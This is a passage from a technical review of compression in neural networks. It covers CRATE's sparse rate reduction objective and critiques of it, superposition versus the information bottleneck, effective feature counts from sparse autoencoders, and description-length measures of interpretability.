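| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% | 82.7% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% | 83.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% | 81.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% | 83.2% |

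At about 22 million parameters, CRATE is 1.6 percentage points behind ViT on ImageNet and half a point behind on CIFAR-100. Yu and colleagues call this very close, and it is a good result for a design derived from a formula. The gap is wider for small networks, though. The smallest ViT slightly outperforms the largest CRATE on ImageNet with less than a tenth of the parameters. The longer paper also reports competitive results on filling in missing parts of images and on predicting text, without aiming for state-of-the-art performance.

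### An attention step that expands

The attention step is meant to reduce Rᶜ, but in an independent test it increased Rᶜ every time. In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) passed random tokens through 12 attention steps with random subspaces and no ISTA steps.

The coding rate can rise even with a single token. The softmax gives that token a weight of 1, so the weighted average is the token itself, and adding it to the original doubles the token. If a one-dimensional token z goes from 1 to 2, a coding rate of ½ log₂(1 + z²) rises from 0.5 to 1.16 bits.

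Hu and colleagues trace the error to an approximation. The coding rate is a sum of logarithms, and near 1 the logarithm of λ is roughly

(λ − 1) − (λ − 1)²/2

Here λ is an eigenvalue that measures how far the tokens spread in one direction. Minimising the whole expression reduces λ, but the derivation drops the first term, and minimising the second term alone increases λ.

Hu and colleagues then trained four versions of the network on two sets of small photographs:

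| Version | Attention step | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | As derived | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| CRATE-N | Sign reversed, so that it does compress | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| CRATE-T | As derived, with the output matrix transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| CRATE | As derived, with a separately learned output matrix | 86.67% | 62.40% |

Reversing the sign improves accuracy considerably, which supports the objective. But the two most accurate versions keep the original sign and change the output matrix in ways the derivation does not justify. The last version is the CRATE that Yu and colleagues used in practice. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that following the objective makes a network work well.

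Whole layers did better than the attention step alone. Hu and colleagues combined all three terms into one score, λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R, which should fall as tokens move through the network. In all four versions with random weights, the score fell over roughly the first nine of 12 layers and then rose. Hu and colleagues suspect that ReLU contributes to the compression.

Training then raised the score at almost every layer. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that training makes the layers better at compressing and sparsifying. Both results could be correct, because the two studies used different images and Yu and colleagues looked at Rᶜ and sparsity separately, without R. Hu and colleagues suggest that random networks compress too much and that training restores information the classifier needs. In that case, the classification loss determines how much compression remains, and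 the best networks do not have the best scores on the objective.

The score is still related to generalisation. Among CRATE networks with 384 numbers per token, those with a lower score tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.445, higher than for any of 22 other measures, although a simple measure of how confidently the network separates the classes came close at 0.415. Hu and colleagues chose this width for their main results because the correlations were clearer there. The score was most closely related to the gap across the four versions and almost unrelated to it when only the batch size varied.

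They also added the score to the training loss, which tests its effect more directly. Accuracy improved in every case, but by only 0.12 percentage points for standard CRATE on each dataset. The largest gain was 1.13 points, for CRATE-C on CIFAR-100.

### Whether ordinary transformers do the same

The most ambitious claim is that existing networks already work this way. It comes from a 2026 book by Buchanan and colleagues, a group that includes three of CRATE's designers. The book presents compression as a universal principle for learning representations, and argues that residual networks, convolutional networks and transformers can all be interpreted as procedures that reduce a coding rate or gain information step by step. It also derives a version of CRATE for text, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones.

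The evidence for this claim is mostly a resemblance between formulas. CRATE's attention step looks like ordinary attention, and its ISTA step takes the place of the MLP. But an ordinary transformer has separate query, key and value matrices, and its MLP has separate input and output weights. These extra weights let it compute many things that are not steps towards a lower coding rate. Similar formulas can also have other explanations. Yu and colleagues mention researchers who worked backwards from popular architectures to objectives the layers would optimise, and usually arrived at complicated expressions with no clear meaning.

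Rᶜ is also hard to measure directly in ordinary transformers, because it depends on the subspaces U, which CRATE stores in its attention weights. Ordinary transformers have separate query, key and value matrices, so no single matrix defines the subspaces, and Hu and colleagues say their score is then not properly defined. They limit their conclusions about generalisation to the CRATE family. A researcher could instead estimate the subspaces from an ordinary network's activations, but would then have to show that the network's layers use them.

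## Whether superposition is a form of compression

Researchers use "compression" to describe both the information bottleneck, in which a layer discards much of the information in its input, and superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition, however, helps the layer retain information about its input. A layer can do both if it discards the features that don't help predict the label and represents the rest in superposition.

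Suppose an input has ten on/off features, each active 5% of the time independently of the others, and only five of them affect the label. Each feature carries 0.29 bits, so the input carries 2.86 bits. A layer with two neurons can drop the five irrelevant features and arrange the directions of the other five in a pentagon. It then discards 1.43 bits and keeps nearly all of the other 1.43. The only combinations of the five relevant features that produce the same activations are "none active" and "all five active", and the second occurs only about once in 3.2 million inputs.

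A simple decoder would still misread some of the other combinations, even though the layer retains the information. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) describes the information as scrambled across the neurons rather than destroyed, so a later system can recover it under the conditions of compressed sensing. But if the five features varied in strength, two active features could often produce the same point as a different pair, and the layer would lose information.

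### What happens when a layer gets narrower

The two accounts differ more clearly about what should happen when a researcher changes the number of neurons:

| Change | Information bottleneck | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer neurons | No change until the layer can't carry the relevant bits, then it loses those that say least about the label | Directions overlap more, and the layer eventually drops the rarest or least important features |
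| More neurons | No change, since irrelevant bits are still not worth keeping | Directions overlap less, and more features get one |

The bottleneck's predictions need a limit on precision, because otherwise one neuron could carry all the information. Shi and colleagues count how many states a layer of limited precision can distinguish. A neuron whose activation lies between −1 and 1, read to the nearest 0.01, has 201 possible values, or 7.65 bits. That is enough to give each of the 32 combinations of five on/off features its own value. But the five features could not be recovered separately by a linear readout from one neuron, so when a layer is too narrow for its features, the problem is usually reading them out rather than a shortage of bits.

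When one neuron has to represent two features that are each active 5% of the time, superposition preserves more information than dropping one of them. Storing the features in opposite directions keeps 0.55 of their 0.57 bits, while dropping one keeps only 0.29 bits.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained versions of the toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented little more than the most common features, and its loss closely matched the total frequency of the features it dropped. When they pushed every feature's direction towards length 1, the network kept nearly all the features, and the loss came from overlaps between their directions. The squared overlaps and the loss were then roughly inversely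 proportional to the number of neurons, unless the feature frequencies were very uneven.

Whether a narrower layer drops features or packs them more tightly therefore depends on its training as well as the data. Weight decay may favour dropping features more generally, since it also made Elad and colleagues' ReLU network compress.

Liu and colleagues argue that language models represent their features in superposition. In four families of open models, the squared overlaps between the output layer's directions for different tokens fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the model's width, and the width-dependent part of the loss fell as N to the power −0.91. Shi and colleagues caution that this analysis treats each token as a feature and doesn't measure the intermediate layers. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/N, so the overlaps show that tokens share dimensions, but not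 that training arranged their directions well.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a more direct test by compressing a layer whose features were known. They trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, with at most eight active on any token, and most of the neurons respond to something a person can describe. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one of these sparse layers, which it did with a relative squared error of 7.8%.

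The smaller layer mixed the features. Each of its neurons drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, while each sparse neuron was concentrated in about 20 of the dense ones. One dense neuron combined words for parts of the body, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. This supports the packing account, but the layer was trained only to copy the original output, including any part that doesn't help to predict the next word, so training put little pressure on it to discard anything.

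### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues define superposition itself as lossy compression and propose a way to measure it. They fit an SAE to a layer and calculate each latent's share of the total activation over many inputs:

pᵢ = total activation of latent i / total activation of all latents

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F/N measures superposition in a layer of N neurons, where F is the effective number of features. Five equally active features give F = 5, so a layer that holds them in two neurons has a superposition of 2.5. If the five features instead account for 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and 6.25% of the activity, F is only 3.7.

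Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference. This is correct in the equal case but not in the unequal one, because five independent features need five perpendicular directions however rarely some are active. F is better understood as a count that gives less weight to rare and weak features. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it for comparisons rather than as a literal count.

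| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons | Correlation of 0.94 between F/N from SAEs and reference values from the weights |
| Reversing and sorting short sequences | F/N does not rise above 1 |
| Dropout, on a task of checking whether sums are odd or even | Up to 50% fewer effective features |
| Grokking, on addition modulo 53 | Sharp drop in F when the network generalises |
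| Pythia, 70 million parameters | F rises in early layers, falls in the middle, then rises and falls again |
| Adversarial training of small image classifiers | F up to twice as high with two classes, up to 60% lower with ten |

The sorting and reversing results fit the theory of superposition well. The models used about 10 effective features for sorting and 12 for reversing. When Bereska and colleagues forced the activations into fewer dimensions than that, the models failed instead of packing the features more tightly. The researchers suggest that these tasks use most features on most inputs, which makes interference too frequent to tolerate.

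Dropout shows that superposition is different from individual neurons responding to several features. A feature has to spread over several neurons to survive when some are switched off, so each neuron responds to a greater mix of features, but the layer has room for fewer features in total. Accuracy also fell with dropout, so some of the lost features were probably useful.

For one MLP layer of the Pythia model, with 512 neurons, the paper reports about 21,000 latents that were active at least sometimes. The entropy formula gave 5,600 effective features, a superposition of about 11. A figure in the same paper puts the peak at 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both ratios are far above 1, but only the 5,600 clearly comes from the formula.

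Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs that are designed to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues suggested that such attacks exploit interference, in which case this training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced superposition in narrow networks and on harder tasks, such as telling ten classes apart. In wide networks and on two-class tasks, the number of effective features, their measure of superposition, usually rose. In a residual network, this number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. Robustness therefore does not require less superposition, at least by this measure.

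All these counts depend on the SAE. With a weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing as the dictionary grew, but it levelled off with stronger penalties. An SAE can also miss much of a layer's structure. Korznikov and colleagues tested one on a sparse model in which each MLP layer's output is exactly a sum of a few known directions. They gave the SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, but the SAE direction closest to each true direction had an average cosine similarity to it of only 0.47. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71.

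### Effective features are not input information

A few small cases show that F can change while the input information stays the same, and the reverse. Suppose a layer represents two on/off features of strength 1, each active half the time, and an SAE recovers them perfectly:

| Case | Effective features F | Input information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The two features are independent | 2 | 2 |
| Exactly one of the two is active on each input | 2 | 1 |
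| Independent, plus a third latent that is always on at 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Independent, with one feature ten times stronger | 1.36 | 2 |

The third latent has the same activation for every input, so it carries no information about which input the layer received, but it raises F by half. This could easily happen in practice, because the SAEs that Bereska and colleagues trained have no constant term in their reconstruction and must use latents to represent any fixed offset in the activations.

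A fall in F is therefore not evidence that a layer has discarded information, and a high F/N doesn't mean that a layer has compressed its input in the bottleneck's sense. Bereska and colleagues connect superposition to bottleneck compression in theory, describing a layer as minimising its input information for a given level of performance, which results in superposition when the layer is too narrow for its features. But their experiments measure only F.

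### Description length

Another approach counts the bits needed to write down an SAE's code. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending a layer's activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the sender has to say which one it is and how strong it is. If L latents are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

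L × (B + log₂ D) bits

This gives a reason to prefer sparse codes without preferring the sparsest possible one. Fewer active latents shorten the message, but a sparser code usually needs a larger dictionary, which makes each latent more expensive to name. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three descriptions of one token's activations in GPT-2, an early language model, with seven bits per strength:

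| Description | Active values | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The activations themselves | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 in the paper, 2,006 by the formula |

The last entry appears to be wrong. Naming one of the possible texts takes 1,999 bits, and the formula adds seven bits for the strength, but the published figure multiplies by seven instead. With the correction, the SAE's description is still the shortest, but by a much smaller margin. The SAE also reconstructs only 93% of the variance, as Ayonrinde and colleagues note, while the other two descriptions lose nothing. The comparison leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, and the third description would need an impossibly large number of them.

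Description length also differs from input information. The first token of a text is one of 50,257, so the activations at that position can carry at most 15.6 bits about the input. Describing those activations with an SAE that has 65 active latents would still take 1,405 bits. The extra bits come from encoding the latents one at a time and ignoring how they depend on one another.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The SAE that gave the shortest description had sensible-looking features, which resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. Less sparse SAEs had features like small dots, and sparser ones had features like whole digits from the dataset. The features were judged by eye on one simple dataset, but the comparison shows that the sparsest code isn't always the most useful.

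### When a shorter code combines features

Description length also gives a rule for when an SAE should split features. Suppose features A and B are each active 10% of the time. An SAE can use one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second code always has fewer active latents, so a sparsity penalty favours it. The number of bits depends on how often A and B occur together:

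| A and B both active | Active latents, two-latent code | Active latents, three-latent code | Bits, two-latent code | Bits, three-latent code | Information in A and B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 8% of the time | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

When two features are independent, a code with a separate latent for each is shorter, so minimizing description length correctly keeps them separate. When they usually occur together, a code with a latent for the combination is shorter. Both codes carry the same information, so mutual information cannot be used to choose between these dictionaries, but description length can.

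The second row also shows a weakness of the criterion, because the chosen code no longer has one latent per feature. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) show in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that the problem is general. They measure the length of a code by its number of active latents, and prove that requiring each latent to match a single concept can never improve the best trade-off between length and accuracy. This requirement can worsen the trade-off when concepts often occur together. In one small experiment, an SAE that started with nearly pure latents rotated towards mixed ones during training because this reduced its reconstruction error.

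Their calculation of the extra penalty assumes that the true directions are orthogonal, so it does not cover superposition in the layer itself. But it shows that an SAE can mix concepts even when the layer represents them separately. A short and accurate description is therefore not enough to identify a network's features. This is also a problem for F, which takes the latents as given.

### Measuring both in the same network

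No study appears to have measured input information and superposition in the same networks. The nearest comparison comes from studies of grokking. De Mello Koch and Ghosh found that input information fell as a transformer learned to generalise on modular division, and Bereska and colleagues found a sharp drop in effective features at the same stage on modular addition. The two quantities may fall together when a network replaces memorised answers with a rule, but the studies used different networks and tasks, and Bereska and colleagues report a single training run.

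Researchers could test both accounts properly in a small network with known features and built-in noise, because the noise keeps the hidden layer's information about the input finite. They could make only half the features relevant to the label and vary the number of neurons. If the bottleneck account is right, the layer should lose the irrelevant features even when it has enough neurons for all the features. Under the superposition account, the relevant features should start to overlap once they outnumber the neurons, provided they are sparse enough. The same layer could lose irrelevant features and have overlapping relevant ones.
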